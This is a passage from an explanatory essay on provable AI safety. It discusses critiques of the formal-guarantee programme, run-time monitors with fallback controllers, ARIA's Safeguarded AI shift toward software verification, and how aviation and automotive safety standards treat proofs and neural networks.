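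Hatfield-Dodds replied to Ammann that the programme is "vaporware", and that run-time monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. The second objection seems too strong, because every guarantee of this kind depends on a model, and a monitor can check that model while the system runs. In the scalar plant, a monitor could raise the alarm at the second step, early enough for a backup such as u = −2x to take over. But the backup must work on the real plant, and a designer who relied on the wrong growth factor might choose one that doesn't.

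Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that proof is feasible, but about powerful general AI when they argue that it is necessary. This objection is harder to answer, because a proof about a power grid gives little reason to expect one for an AI that talks to people.

Funding has since moved towards software. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said the programme was moving from tools for controlling physical systems to broader mathematical assurance, including verifying software and hardware. It attributes the change to rapid progress in AI. In its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, ARIA plans for large numbers of AI agents to produce formally verified work, and it now aims to demonstrate its tools in cybersecurity.

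Software is easier to prove things about because the program's code already describes exactly much of what the proof has to cover. AI is also reducing the work of writing proofs. Murray, for example, developed the rounding theory and its Rocq proofs with AI tools. But this doesn't help a designer who has measured the growth factor wrongly.

### What safety standards accept

Established safety standards do not require a proof of the whole closed loop. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software since 2011, developers trace code back to written requirements and test it. A supplement, DO-333, lets them use formal analysis for some of this evidence. Neural networks fit this scheme badly because a trained weight does not correspond to any particular requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance therefore calls for evidence about the training data, the intended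 operating conditions and the trained model's performance on new cases.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers road-vehicle hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system misreading a scene. Developers can use analysis, simulation and road tests to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They can include a proof about the controller in that argument, but they still have to justify the proof's model of the car and the road.
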